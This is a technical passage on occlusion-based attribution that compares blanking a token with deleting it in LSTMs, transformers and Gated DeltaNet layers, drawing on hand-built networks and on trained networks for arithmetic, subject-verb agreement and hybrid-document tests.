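When a gate multiplies a signal, layer-wise relevance propagation can assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues defend this rule because gates are meant to control the flow of information without being information themselves. Occlusion doesn't separate the two roles, so a word that only changes the gates for its neighbours can score as highly as one that expresses the sentiment.

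### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that reads from the last token to the first. If the final layer adds a forward part and a backward part, the occlusion score is also a sum of two parts. When the token at position $t$ is removed, the forward network reads the tokens after it from an altered state, and the backward network reads the tokens before it from an altered state. The removal can therefore affect how the classifier reads every other token.

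The damage from blanking also spreads in both directions. In the example with 21 identical tokens, a second network with the same settings would lose most where the first loses least, so the scores would no longer slope towards the end of the text. The tokens would tie, as they should, but their blanking score of 1.48 would be more than three times too large, since their deletion score is 0.4.

In a stacked recurrent network, the first layer's output at the blanked position is usually not zero, so the second layer doesn't receive a blank there. It also receives altered vectors at the other positions.

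### Transformers

Each position in a transformer uses attention to take a weighted average of information from other positions, so there is no running state for a blank to damage. The network gets the order of the tokens from position information. Deleting a token shifts all later tokens by one place and brings its neighbours together. Masking a token, in the sense of blocking attention to and from it, leaves the others where they were. But attention weights sum to one, so the weight taken from the masked token goes to the rest.

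Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, compared masking function words (such as "the", "of" and "is") with deleting them. They trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer, from scratch on English Wikipedia and on versions with altered function words. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, after masking or deleting all the function words. Overall, deletion lowered accuracy more than masking did. They conclude that the positions of function words help the models even when the words are unavailable.

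The masking results are weaker evidence than the deletion results. Every model did significantly worse after deletion, but the effects of masking varied more between training runs. Masking caused the largest drop in the version of English where ten invented words replaced each function word, but this was one of two versions where the drop was not statistically significant.

Deletion may also do harm for reasons other than shifted positions. It removes information about where the function words stood, and it puts words side by side that the model rarely saw together. Loss of information must account for some of the harm, because a model trained without function words reached only 60.7% on the stripped sentences, which were normal input for that model, while the model trained on natural English reached 72.7% on the intact ones. The experiment also removed many words at once, so it provides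 little evidence about the size of the effect for a single token.

### Recurrent layers in current language models

Some current language models use recurrent layers alongside attention. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, study one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Gated DeltaNet and the related Mamba-2 carry a memory matrix $\mathbf{S}_t$ from token to token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give their update rules as

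$$\mathbf{S}_t = \alpha_t \mathbf{S}_{t-1} + \mathbf{v}_t \mathbf{k}_t^\top \qquad \text{(Mamba-2)}$$
$$\mathbf{S}_t = \alpha_t \mathbf{S}_{t-1}(\mathbf{I} - \beta_t \mathbf{k}_t \mathbf{k}_t^\top) + \beta_t \mathbf{v}_t \mathbf{k}_t^\top \qquad \text{(Gated DeltaNet)}$$

Each token supplies a value $\mathbf{v}_t$, which the layer stores under a key $\mathbf{k}_t$. The forget gate $\alpha_t$ is a single number that shrinks the whole memory. In Gated DeltaNet, $\beta_t$ controls how far the new value replaces what the memory already held under that key.

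If a blank produces a zero key and a zero value, both rules reduce to $\mathbf{S}_t = \alpha_t \mathbf{S}_{t-1}$. The blank adds nothing to the memory but still shrinks it, because $\alpha_t$ is always below 1, so neither layer meets the equality condition exactly.

The shortfall may be small. *Mamba* (2023), which describes Mamba-2's predecessor, gives the initial settings of its decay. With those settings, the slowest-decaying entry of the memory keeps between 90.5% and 99.9% of its value on a zero input. The tenth entry, which decays ten times as fast, keeps between 37% and 99%. Training then changes these figures, so they don't measure the effect of a blank in a trained model.

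A loss of 0.1% would hardly affect one occlusion score, but small losses accumulate over a long text. Yang and colleagues tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could recall a pass key from repetitive filler text. Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 98.8% at about 2,000 tokens to 30.4% at about 8,000, which they attribute to excessive decay. DeltaNet, which has no forget gate, still scored 98.8% at the longer length. The comparison suggests that even steps with little content can weaken what a trained layer has stored, although filler words are not zero vectors.

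The forget gates in these layers depend only on the current input, whereas an LSTM's also depend on the previous hidden state. Yang and colleagues explain that removing the dependence on the hidden state allows efficient parallel processing. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes the same property for all the quantities that control Mamba's memory. In a single layer that computes its keys and values from the current token alone, removing token $t$ leaves the later tokens' gates, keys and values unchanged, so the layer only carries forward the difference that the removal made to its state.

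In real models, the effect of blanking or deleting a token depends partly on its neighbours. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes how Mamba-2 first combines neighbouring tokens through short convolutions, and Gated DeltaNet does the same for its keys and values. A blanked position can therefore receive a key and a value made from the tokens just before it, while deletion gives the next few tokens new neighbours. Gated DeltaNet also scales its keys to a length of 1, so even a small contribution from a neighbour can become a full-sized key. The blank step then overwrites part of what the memory held under that key.

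Depth has a similar effect. Each block's output is the next block's input, so a changed memory in the first block changes the second block's input vectors for later tokens. In the second block, the gates, keys and values of those tokens do depend on the removed token.

Blanking a token's vector at the start of Mamba-2 changes both the token's content and its effect on the memory's decay, because the network computes both from that vector. Removing only the content would require a different operation. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, uses one to calculate how earlier tokens affect a stretch of text. Its algorithm sets the stretch's inputs to zero but keeps the decay factors computed from the real tokens.

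Liang and colleagues replace each token they want to explain with an end-of-sequence marker instead of a zero vector. Because the token is replaced rather than deleted, the memory still updates at that position, using the marker's key, value and gates. When the forget gate and the incoming memory both differ from the original run, part of the change in $\alpha_t \mathbf{S}_{t-1}$ comes from the two together. Assigning that part to the gate or to the memory gives two ways to divide the total change, and Liang and colleagues average them.

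## LSTMs built by hand for counting, subsequences and brackets

A heatmap from a trained network is hard to evaluate. If it highlights a strange word, the explanation method may have gone wrong, or the network may rely on that word. Hao ruled out the second possibility by setting every weight of his LSTMs by hand. He knew what each unit stored, and his networks solve their tasks perfectly, so poor training can't explain an odd heatmap.

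He prints his results as coloured heatmaps without numbers, so the scores below come from the weights in his appendix. The explanations also come from those weights unless the text credits them to him. In this section, "occlusion" means blanking.

### Four networks and five methods

| Network | Task | What the memory holds | Memory units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting network | more a's than b's | one counter | 1 |
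| Counter network | subsequences | seven counters | 7 |
| Automaton network | subsequences | the automaton's state and the latest letter | 4 per state |
| Stack network | brackets | the unclosed brackets | $2k+1$ for up to $k$ brackets |

An automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol. The counter network and the automaton network solve the same task in different ways, so any difference between their heatmaps must come from their designs.

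Hao compared occlusion with saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Saliency is the derivative of the logit with respect to the input. Gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the input's value. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the input's value by the average derivative as the whole input grows from zeros to its actual values. Each of these methods scores every number in a token's vector, and the token's score is the sum. Hao then compared the heatmaps with the ones he expected for the three tasks.

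### Counting

The counting network's three gates stay at $\sigma(50)$, which is practically 1. Its single memory unit gains $v = \tanh(u)$ for each a and loses $v$ for each b. With Hao's setting of $u = 0.5$, $v$ is 0.462. The logit for *True* is the $\tanh$ of the memory, and the logit for *False* is a constant of about 0.22. (The main text and the appendix give slightly different constants, but both work.)

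For `aaabb`, the memory ends at 0.462 and the logit for *True* is 0.432.

| Symbol blanked | Final memory | Logit for *True* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| any a | 0 | 0 | +0.432 |
| any b | 0.924 | 0.728 | −0.296 |

The scores for the a's and b's have opposite signs, as expected, but differ in size because $\tanh$ flattens away from zero. Blanking an a moves the memory across the steep part of the curve, while blanking a b moves it up to a flatter part. Hao reports that whenever the two counts differ, the rarer symbol gets the smaller score. The five scores add up to 0.70, well above the logit.

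Integrated gradients assigns +0.432 to each `a` and −0.432 to each `b`, and these scores add up to exactly the logit. Gradient × input assigns +0.320 and −0.320. He found a full match with his expectations only for these two methods on this task.

The flattening has a larger effect on lopsided strings. For a string of ten a's, the logit is almost exactly 1, and blanking any one a lowers it by only 0.0003. The heatmap would be nearly empty even though the a's produced the whole logit. Any one a is unnecessary given the other nine, as with the redundant letters in the subsequence task.

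The heatmap also depends on which output is scored. Every heatmap for the class *False* is blank because Hao fixed that class's logit at a constant. The network classifies `bbbaa` as *False*, so occlusion doesn't explain its answer. Scoring the probability of *False* would avoid this, because the probability also depends on the logit for *True*. Each b in `bbbaa` would then score about +0.10 and each a about −0.06.

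### Subsequences with counters

The counter network has four counters for the letters read so far and three more for the b's, c's and d's that complete a subsequence with an earlier letter. After `aaabbc`, the letter counters hold 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the completion counters hold 2, 1 and 0, all multiplied by $v = \tanh(0.7) = 0.604$. The logit for *True* is the sum of the $\tanh$ values of the three completion counters.

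The letter counters control the input gates of the completion counters. For example, the gate for completed b's stays shut until the network has read an a. A zero vector writes nothing and the forget gates stay open, so a blank leaves all seven counters unchanged. This network therefore meets the condition under which blanking a token is equivalent to deleting it.

In `acb`, the a and the b score 0.53 each and the c scores 0, as expected. The a adds nothing to the completion counters, but it gets a score because blanking it shuts the gate that the b needs.

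In `aacb`, the b scores 0.54, but each a scores close to 0 because the other a is enough to open the gate. Hao reports 0 for both a's. His weights give about 0.008 for each, because a single a opens the gate to 0.98 and two open it fully, but a difference that small would hardly show in a heatmap.

The network does better on `aabb`. With a classifier that outputs only yes or no, deletion gives all four letters a score of 0. The network's logit also reflects how many b's completed a subsequence, so blanking either b lowers it from 0.84 to 0.54 and gives that b a score of 0.30, although the answer stays yes. Each a still scores less than 0.01.

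### Subsequences with an automaton

The automaton network's forget gate stays at $\sigma(-50)$, practically 0, so each step erases the memory and writes the automaton's new state. The network computes this state from the current letter and the previous hidden state. An all-zero hidden state represents the start, before the network has read anything. The logit for *True* is 0.64 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

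On a blank step the network erases its memory and writes nothing in its place. The hidden state becomes all zeros, which the network treats as the start state, as Hao points out. In the notation of the previous section, $A(s, 0)$ is the start state $s_0$ whatever $s$ was, so

$$R_t^{\text{blank}} = L_t(s_t) - L_t(s_0).$$

The first term is the logit for the whole string, and the second is the logit for the suffix read on its own. The score of a letter in the middle of the string is therefore the effect of deleting that letter and everything before it.

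In `acb`, blanking `a` leaves the network to read `cb` from the start, and the answer is no. Blanking `c` also gives no, because the reset erases `a` too and leaves only `b`. Blanking `b` returns the network to the start state with nothing left to read, and the logit is 0. All three letters score 0.64, even though `c` is irrelevant.

In `aacb`, blanking the first `a` leaves the suffix `acb`, which still contains `ab`, so that `a` scores 0. The suffixes after the other three letters contain no target subsequence, so each of those letters scores 0.64.

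In `abcab`, the suffixes after the first, second and third letters are `bcab`, `cab` and `ab`. Each still contains a subsequence that makes the answer yes, so the first three letters score 0. The last two letters score 0.64. The heatmap omits the first `ab` and the `bc`, though either alone would make the answer yes.

Every heatmap for a string that the network accepts has a run of zeros followed by a run of equal scores, because once a suffix contains no subsequence, shorter suffixes can't contain one either. The second run begins at the last letter that forms a subsequence with something after it.

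Hao says that a score is nonzero exactly when the network classifies the suffix differently from the whole string. The final letter is an exception, because the start state gives both classes a logit of 0. In `aacc`, which is *False*, the last c scores 0.64 for *False*, although the empty string is also *False*.

| String | Counter network, blanking | Automaton network, blanking | Automaton network, deletion |
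|---|---|---|---|
| `acb` | 0.53, 0, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.64, 0, 0.64 |
| `aacb` | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0, 0, 0, 0.64 |
| `abcab` | 0.30, 0.83, 0.53, 0.00, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0, 0.64, 0.64 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The heatmaps differ most for `abcab`. In the counter network, the first b scores highest because it completes `ab` and makes `bc` possible, and the second a scores almost 0. In the automaton network, the first b scores 0 and the second a scores highest.

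### One behaviour, two heatmaps

The two networks give the same answer for every string of letters. They differ on `acb` only when a zero vector, which is not a letter of the task, replaces the c. Replacing the c with another letter would not change the answer, because the a would still come before the b.

A small change to the automaton network isolates the cause. Replace its forget gate, $\sigma(-m)$ with $m = 50$, by

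$$f_t = \sigma\big(m\,(1 - 2\textstyle\sum_j x_{t,j})\big),$$

where $x_{t,j}$ are the numbers in the current token's vector. For any letter they sum to 1, so the gate is $\sigma(-m)$ as before. For a zero vector they sum to 0 and the gate opens, so the network keeps its memory. The altered network performs exactly the same calculations on every string of letters, and its logits are identical. But a blank now has the same effect as a deletion, and the c in `acb` scores 0 instead of 0.64. Nobody could distinguish the two versions by testing them on strings of letters.

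Hao discusses implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. Occlusion doesn't violate this principle, because the original and altered networks compute different functions once zero vectors count as possible inputs. But satisfying the principle does little to help someone who wants to know how the classifier handles letters, because the score of the c depends entirely on an input that the classifier would never receive in use.

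### Brackets

The stack network stores the unclosed brackets in order, with the latest on top. One cell holds the top bracket, as 1 for `(` and −1 for `[`, and a row of lower cells holds the others. Other units record the height of the stack and whether it is empty. The logit for `)` is the $\tanh$ of the top cell, and the logit for `]` is the negative of that, so each is either 0.76 or −0.76 when the stack is not empty.

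When the network reads an opening bracket, it performs a push by copying the old top into the next free lower cell, writing the new bracket on top and raising the height by one. When it reads a closing bracket, it performs a pop by moving the second bracket from the top up to the top cell, clearing the cell it came from and lowering the height by one. During a pop, the input gates of the lower cells must stay shut, or the network would copy the old top down as it does in a push.

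In the appendix, a closing bracket's only direct effect is to shut those gates. The network does the rest of a pop by default when no opening bracket arrives. A blank therefore moves the second bracket up and lowers the height, as in a pop, but it also copies the old top down, as in a push. The bracket that should have disappeared stays in a lower cell, above the rest of the stack.

For `([[([`, the correct answer is `]` and the last bracket should score highest, but Hao reports that occlusion doesn't highlight it. Before the last symbol, the stack is `([[(`. Replacing the last symbol with a blank moves the square bracket below the `(` to the top, so the answer is still `]` and the score is 0. Deleting the symbol would have left the `(` on top and given the last bracket a score of 1.52. Blanking any earlier bracket also has no effect, because the final `[` becomes the new top whatever lies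 below it, so with these weights every score in the heatmap for `]` is 0.

For `[([][()`, the answer is `]` because the fifth symbol is still open. Hao reports that occlusion highlights one other bracket in this string. Tracing the computation with the network's weights shows that it is the third symbol, a `[` that the fourth symbol closes. The stack is `[(` when the network reaches the third symbol. Replacing that symbol with a blank moves the stack's `[` to the top and leaves a copy of the `(` in the second lower cell, where the remaining steps never clear it. The final `)` then triggers a pop, which brings up this copy instead of the fifth symbol. The answer changes to `)`, so the third symbol scores 1.52, the same as the bracket that determines the correct answer.

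The heatmap is right for `([[([]`, where only the matching `(` gets a nonzero score. Hao also reports one highlighted bracket in `([[]])`, which has no unclosed brackets. The printed weights give every symbol in that string a score of 0, so they don't explain this result.

### How the other methods failed

The other four methods failed in different ways. Saliency gave every token in the counting task a score of 0, because the derivatives for a and b cancel when added. All three gradient methods gave blank heatmaps for the brackets, because the network operates on the flat ends of $\tanh$, where the derivatives vanish. In the automaton network, saliency, gradient × input and relevance propagation scored only the last letter when explaining the predicted class, and integrated gradients showed no obvious pattern. In the counter network, relevance propagation gave no relevance to the first letter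 of a subsequence, because that letter affects the logit only through a gate. Relevance propagation did best on the brackets, where it found the matching bracket whenever there was one, though it sometimes gave smaller scores to other unclosed brackets.

### The ablation test

Hao also compared the methods numerically on the subsequence task. He generated 100 random strings with the answer *True*. For each string, he removed the letter with the highest score, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no subsequence remained. The result is the average share of the string removed, so lower is better.

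| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |

Removing letters at random took 96.1% of the string, and the best possible result was 42.7%. On the automaton network, occlusion was the only method that clearly beat random removal. It also did better there than on the counter network, whose heatmaps look far more sensible. The results varied by about 12 points from string to string, but with 100 strings, a nine-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

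Hao's explanation is that occlusion can identify letters whose removal destroys subsequences. This is true of the first letter in the run of equal scores, which always forms a subsequence with a later letter. Other letters in the run have the same score but may be irrelevant, like the c in `acb`. The outcome therefore depends on which of the tied letters the test removes.

The last two letters of the string `abcab` tie, so the result depends on how the test breaks ties. It has to remove three letters before the answer changes if it always removes the leftmost of the tied letters, and four if it always removes the rightmost. The best possible choice is to remove the two b's.

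Hao doesn't say how the test broke ties, but his figures suggest that it removed the leftmost tied letter. Always removing the rightmost would trim the string from its end, as the methods that score only the last letter do. Those methods removed 96.0% of the letters. Trimming a random string from its end leaves 2.8 letters on average, so 96.0% implies strings of about 70 letters. At that length, always removing the leftmost tied letter would remove about 52%, close to the reported 52.6%. If the test had removed the rightmost instead, the same heatmaps would have done no better than random removal.

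The weaker result on the counter network probably comes from redundancy. A random string of 70 letters contains many copies of each letter, and the completion counters are far along the flat part of $\tanh$. If ten b's follow the a's, blanking one b lowers the logit by about 0.00003. Choices in the early rounds of the test therefore depend on scores that are all close to zero. In the automaton network, a blank also removes everything before it, so the other copies can't mask its effect and some letter always scores 0.64.

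The test gives a method credit for ranking a useful letter first, and most of the heatmap doesn't affect the result. It also deletes letters, whereas the occlusion scores come from blanking them, and the two operations differ in the automaton network.

### Are the expected heatmaps right?

Hao derives his expected heatmaps from the tasks, but other expectations are possible. In the counting task, he expects a's and b's to have scores of roughly equal size. The scores of +0.43 and −0.30 correctly measure how far the logit would move without one a or one b. Their unequal size is a flaw only if the scores are supposed to show each symbol's contribution to the count.

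The right explanation for the string `abcab` is more debatable. Hao expects all five letters to receive credit because each belongs to a subsequence. But the automaton accepts the string after the second letter and nothing later can change that, so an explanation based on when the answer was settled would credit only the first a and the first b. Relevance propagation credits the final b, which is also defensible because the network rewrites its memory at every step, and the memory that produced the logit was written at the final b. Occlusion credits the last two letters, which the network would need if its memory kept nothing from the earlier ones.

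By any of these standards, the c in `acb` deserves less credit than the a and the b. It isn't part of any subsequence, and replacing it with another letter wouldn't change the answer. The third symbol of `[([][()` is harder to judge, because in a correctly nested string the `]` after it must close that bracket. But the bracket doesn't determine the answer, and its score depends on a stray copy that no sequence of real brackets would produce.

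### The limits of hand-set weights

Networks with gates this close to 0 and 1 are unusual, and some of the failures depend on these extreme values. In the counting task, relevance propagation gave scores of 0 to any opening stretch of a string that had equal numbers of a's and b's. Hao tested whether less extreme gates would help. With the gates at $\sigma(7)$, the network still classified all 1,000 test strings correctly, and the problem appeared in 22.0% of them, compared with 99.8% at $\sigma(12)$.

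Milder settings can also make a network misclassify strings. Hao says that several versions of the counter network all classify strings identically, but by his own figures the version with $u = 0.6$ gets `accb` wrong. Its logit for *True* on that string is 0.15, which is below the constant for *False*. In this version, a single `a` opens the gate for completed `b`'s to only about 0.28.

The reset in the automaton network doesn't depend on such extreme values. A forget gate at 0.02 would still erase 98% of the memory on a blank step. The reset happens because the network rewrites its memory at every step, which trained LSTMs may or may not do. Hao cites evidence that trained LSTMs learn to use memory units as counters, which makes the counter network the more realistic of the two. The automaton network adapts a theoretical construction for simpler recurrent networks. It proves that a perfect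 classifier can have misleading occlusion scores, but not how often this happens in practice.

Hao concludes that heatmaps deserve scepticism because nobody knows what kind of computation a trained network performs or whether the explanation method suits it. For blanking, part of this is easy to check by giving the network a zero vector after various prefixes and comparing its state before and after. The counter network's state would stay the same, while the automaton network's state would drop to zero every time.

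## Trained recurrent networks on arithmetic, agreement and image captions

Hao set a network's weights by hand, which made it possible to know in advance what a good explanation looks like. Another way is to train a network on a task in which each token has an obvious role. A trained network is less artificial, but nobody knows exactly how it solves the task. The main tests of this kind date from 2016 to 2019 and use networks that are small by current standards.

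### Adding and subtracting

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. Each step of the sequence is a pair of values, one of which is always zero. The two numbers that count are in the first slot of their pairs, and the distractors are in the second slot. An invented example is

$$(0, 0.7),\ (0.9, 0),\ (0, 0.5),\ (0.6, 0),\ (0, 0.8).$$

The answer is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. Below, $n_a$ is the first of the two numbers and $n_b$ the second.

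The networks were as small as possible, each with one memory unit and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The mean squared error on these was below $10^{-4}$, so the answers were typically within 0.01 of the correct values.

A good explanation should score each number by its contribution to the answer. The first number should score $n_a$, the second $n_b$ in addition and $-n_b$ in subtraction, and the distractors zero. Arras and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and the two numbers, and the share of total absolute relevance those numbers received. They occluded a step by blanking it.

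Occlusion was almost perfect for addition. Its scores had a 99.99% correlation with each number, and the two numbers together received 99.8% of the relevance. For subtraction, the correlation was 99.0% for the first number but −69.0% for the second, where it should have been −100%. The two numbers received only 25.4% of the relevance, compared with about 15% if every step had scored the same.

Occlusion's scores for the two numbers also did not add up to the output, with a mean squared gap of 0.05. Judging by the range of the numbers, giving every step a score of zero would have produced a gap of about 0.042, so occlusion did no better than that on this measure.

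The results varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the second correlation and 17 points for the share of relevance. All 50 networks give nearly the same answers to proper sequences, so most of the variation must come from how they respond to blanks.

### A missing number or an unfamiliar blank

Arras and colleagues suggest that the network handles a missing number badly because every training sequence contained two, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the subtraction task, occlusion assigns about three quarters of the relevance to distractors, and blanking a distractor leaves both numbers in place. The addition networks were also trained only on sequences with two numbers, yet occlusion worked on them.

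A missing number does cause trouble in subtraction, for a reason that lies in the task. (The argument in the rest of this subsection is not from the paper.) Let $\varphi(n)$ be the network's output when the sequence contains only one relevant number, $n$. Suppose for now that a blank has the same effect as a distractor. The scores are then

$$R_a = n_a - n_b - \varphi(n_b), \qquad R_b = n_a - n_b - \varphi(n_a).$$

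With subtraction, the network must output $\varphi(n) = -n$ for the first number to score $n_a$, but $\varphi(n) = n$ for the second to score $-n_b$. It can't do both, because removing one number destroys the context that gave the other its sign, and nothing left in the sequence shows whether the remaining number came first or second. With addition there is no conflict, because both scores require $\varphi(n) = n$.

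The conflict also limits the correlations. A network that outputs $n$ for a lone number would have correlations of 45% for the first number and −100% for the second, while one that outputs $-n$ would have 100% and −45%. Given the measured 99.0% for the first number, the correlation for the second could be no stronger than about −47%. It was measured at −69.0%, which suggests that the blanks had an effect that a distractor would not have had.

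The distractor scores support the same conclusion. Deleting a distractor leaves a valid sequence that is one step shorter and has the same answer. The networks solve such sequences almost exactly, so deletion would give distractors scores close to zero. Their large share under blanking must therefore come from the zero vector that replaces them. The training data contained no all-zero steps, because every step included a number with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

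An invented example shows how such a step could do damage. Suppose the input gate receives $4 - 20m$ from a distractor of size $m$. For any $m$ between 0.5 and 1, the gate stays below 0.003 and the network writes almost nothing from the distractor. A blank, with $m = 0$, opens the gate to $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$, and the network writes almost all of its candidate value, whatever that is. Training does not penalize this arrangement.

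The same arrangement would not work in the addition task, where the numbers could be negative, because a distractor of −0.5 would open the gate completely. The addition networks therefore had to handle distractors on both sides of zero, which probably made zero harmless. In the subtraction task, all the numbers were positive, so zero lay outside the range the networks had learned. The two tasks differ both in the sign of their numbers and in whether order matters, and either difference could have contributed to the failure.

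Retraining the subtraction networks with all-zero steps mixed in among the distractors would show which explanation is right. If the distractors received relevance because the networks hadn't seen all-zero steps in training, nearly all of it should move to the two numbers, although their correlations still couldn't both be perfect. The distractors would keep their share if the missing number were the cause. Training addition networks on only positive numbers would show how much of the difference between the tasks is due to order.

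*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if the model was trained on, or explicitly regularized for, the altered inputs that the attribution uses. By that standard, blanking was not a valid test of the arithmetic networks, even the addition networks for which it gave the right scores.

### Scoring a number without removing it

Layer-wise relevance propagation uses only the original run. It passes the output back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. Suppose the network adds 0.9 to its memory for the first number and −0.6 for the second, keeps its forget gate at 1 and outputs its final memory of 0.3. If no relevance flows back through the hidden state, the numbers score 0.9 and −0.6. The second score is negative because the network added a negative value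 when the first number was still present. If the forget gate is below 1, an earlier token's score shrinks with each later step, as Arras and colleagues show in their chapter on LSTMs.

*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which also leaves the sequence intact. It splits every value inside the LSTM into two parts, one due to a chosen word or phrase and one due to everything else. The final hidden state is a sum $\beta_T + \gamma_T$, and the chosen word's score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top \beta_T$, where $w_c$ holds the final layer's weights for that class. The gates and the $\tanh$ functions act on sums, and their outputs do not divide exactly into the two parts, so the method approximates them with linear pieces. It also needs a separate pass for each word.

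The table gives the results for the arithmetic tasks. The four versions of relevance propagation differ in how they divide relevance when a gate multiplies a signal. One gives all the relevance to the signal, one divides it equally between the gate and the signal, and the other two divide it in proportion to the two values or to their absolute values.

| Method | Addition: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Addition: share on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Subtraction: share on the two numbers |
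|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.99%, 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0%, −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Gradient × input | 99.96%, 99.95% | 99.7% | 97.9%, −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Propagation, all to signal | 99.995%, 99.995% | 99.95% | 98.5%, −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Propagation, equal | 29.0%, 51.5% | 54.1% | 7.7%, −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Propagation, proportional | 0.8%, 10.1% | 18.1% | 3.1%, −8.4% | 15.0% |
| Propagation, absolute | 7.0%, 12.4% | 18.0% | 1.2%, −23.0% | 15.1% |
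| Contextual decomposition | 99.997%, 99.997% | 99.9% | −25.9%, −50.0% | 49.4% |

Only gradient × input and the first version of relevance propagation passed both tests. Contextual decomposition failed on subtraction even though it removes nothing, so keeping the context intact is not enough to pass. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were too close to fully open or fully shut for the linear approximation to work. For example, if a gate received 4 from one word and 4 from the rest of the text, it would open to 0.9997, but either source alone would open it to 0.982. The two sources would be nearly redundant, with no obvious way to split the gate's value between them.

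In their chapter, Arras and colleagues report that relevance propagation gives worse results on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suggest that the gates in larger networks may also store the input numbers. If so, a rule that gives gates no relevance would miss some of the information. They add that the same thing can happen on the addition task when all the numbers are positive, which is another reason to separate the effects of sign and order.

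They also tested the method on a simple game in which an agent collects coins that count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM predicted the final reward from the sequence of events. When all relevance went to signals, relevance propagation assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, because the moneybag affected the prediction by opening the input gate for the coins. Dividing the relevance equally or proportionally gave the moneybag some relevance, but those rules had failed at arithmetic, so no rule they tested succeeded at both tasks.

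Arras and colleagues did not try occlusion on the game. With a perfect predictor and a clean removal, occlusion would easily identify the moneybag, because the coins are worth nothing without it. But the occlusion scores would add up to twice the reward, as they do for `acb`.

Arras and colleagues present the arithmetic test as a minimum requirement, since a method that passes it may still fail on harder tasks. Failing it may also be a poor guide to how a method performs elsewhere. On film reviews, occlusion was among the best methods in their word-removal test, although that test measures much the same thing as occlusion does.

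### Finding the subject of a verb

Poerner and colleagues compared blanking with deletion directly. Their first test uses subject-verb agreement in English. A network reads the part of a Wikipedia sentence that comes before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the right answer is singular because the subject is "link". When the network predicts correctly, an explanation method earns a point if it gives the subject its highest score.

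They trained four recurrent networks: an LSTM, a GRU (which has fewer gates) and "quasi-recurrent" versions of both (QLSTM and QGRU), which compute their gates from a few neighbouring words instead of the previous state. The table shows how often each method picked out the subject when it removed one word at a time.

| Network | Deletion | Blanking | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 81% | 91% | 90% |
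| QGRU | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| LSTM | 79% | 86% | 86% |
| QLSTM | 80% | 86% | 91% |

Always choosing the word before the verb would score 66% or 67%, and choosing at random would score 27%. Blanking a word with a zero vector beat deleting it by 4 to 10 points in every network, and matched relevance propagation in the GRU and the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues assume that deletion disrupts the syntax too much, and think a zero vector may disrupt it less because it holds the word's place.

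This is plausible, because deleting "by" from the example leaves "the link provided the editor above", in which "provided" looks like the main verb. A blank would at least leave a gap there. Another possible reason, which the paper does not discuss, is that blanks can inflate the scores of later words, as in the earlier example with 21 identical tokens. The subject comes directly before the verb in about two thirds of these sentences, so a bias towards later words would often pick the right one by chance.

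The paper's other results offer little support for the idea that blanking owed its lead to a bias towards the end of the input. Poerner and colleagues also recorded how often the highest score fell on any noun with the predicted number. When the networks were right, blanking beat deletion on this measure by 8, 1, 3 and 4 points in the GRU, QGRU, LSTM and QLSTM. When the networks were wrong, guessing the last word worked only 21% to 27% of the time, instead of about 76%. A bias towards the end should therefore have made blanking's lead shrink a lot, but it fell by only one or two points in each network. Comparing the methods on sentences where the subject is far from the verb would be a better test.

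We can't expect either method to find the subject every time. In the example, "editor" is singular too, so the network may still predict a singular verb without "link". The subject then scores low even if the network had relied on it, for the same reason that each `a` in `aab` scores 0.

### Hybrid documents

The second test uses longer texts that can be classified from short phrases. Poerner and colleagues shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents and had a network classify each one. An explanation method earns a point if its highest-scoring word comes from a document whose true class matches the network's prediction. If the network labels a hybrid as electronics, for example, the word should come from an electronics post.

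The experiments used Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The networks were larger than those in the agreement test, and the recurrent ones read the text in both directions.

| Network | Yelp: deletion | Yelp: blanking | Newsgroups: deletion | Newsgroups: blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 79% | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| QGRU | 82% | 71% | 75% | 73% |
| LSTM | 85% | 74% | 54% | 60% |
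| QLSTM | 87% | 84% | 76% | 77% |

Blanking mostly loses its advantage over deletion in these tests, so replacing a word with a zero vector is not always less disruptive than deleting it. On the Yelp reviews, deletion scored 11 points higher than blanking in both the LSTM and the QGRU. Random choice scores 67% to 70% on these reviews because most hybrids contain many sentences of the predicted class, so blanking was only a few points better than chance in those two networks. On the newsgroup posts, where random choice scores about 20%, blanking did better in the LSTM and the other differences were small.

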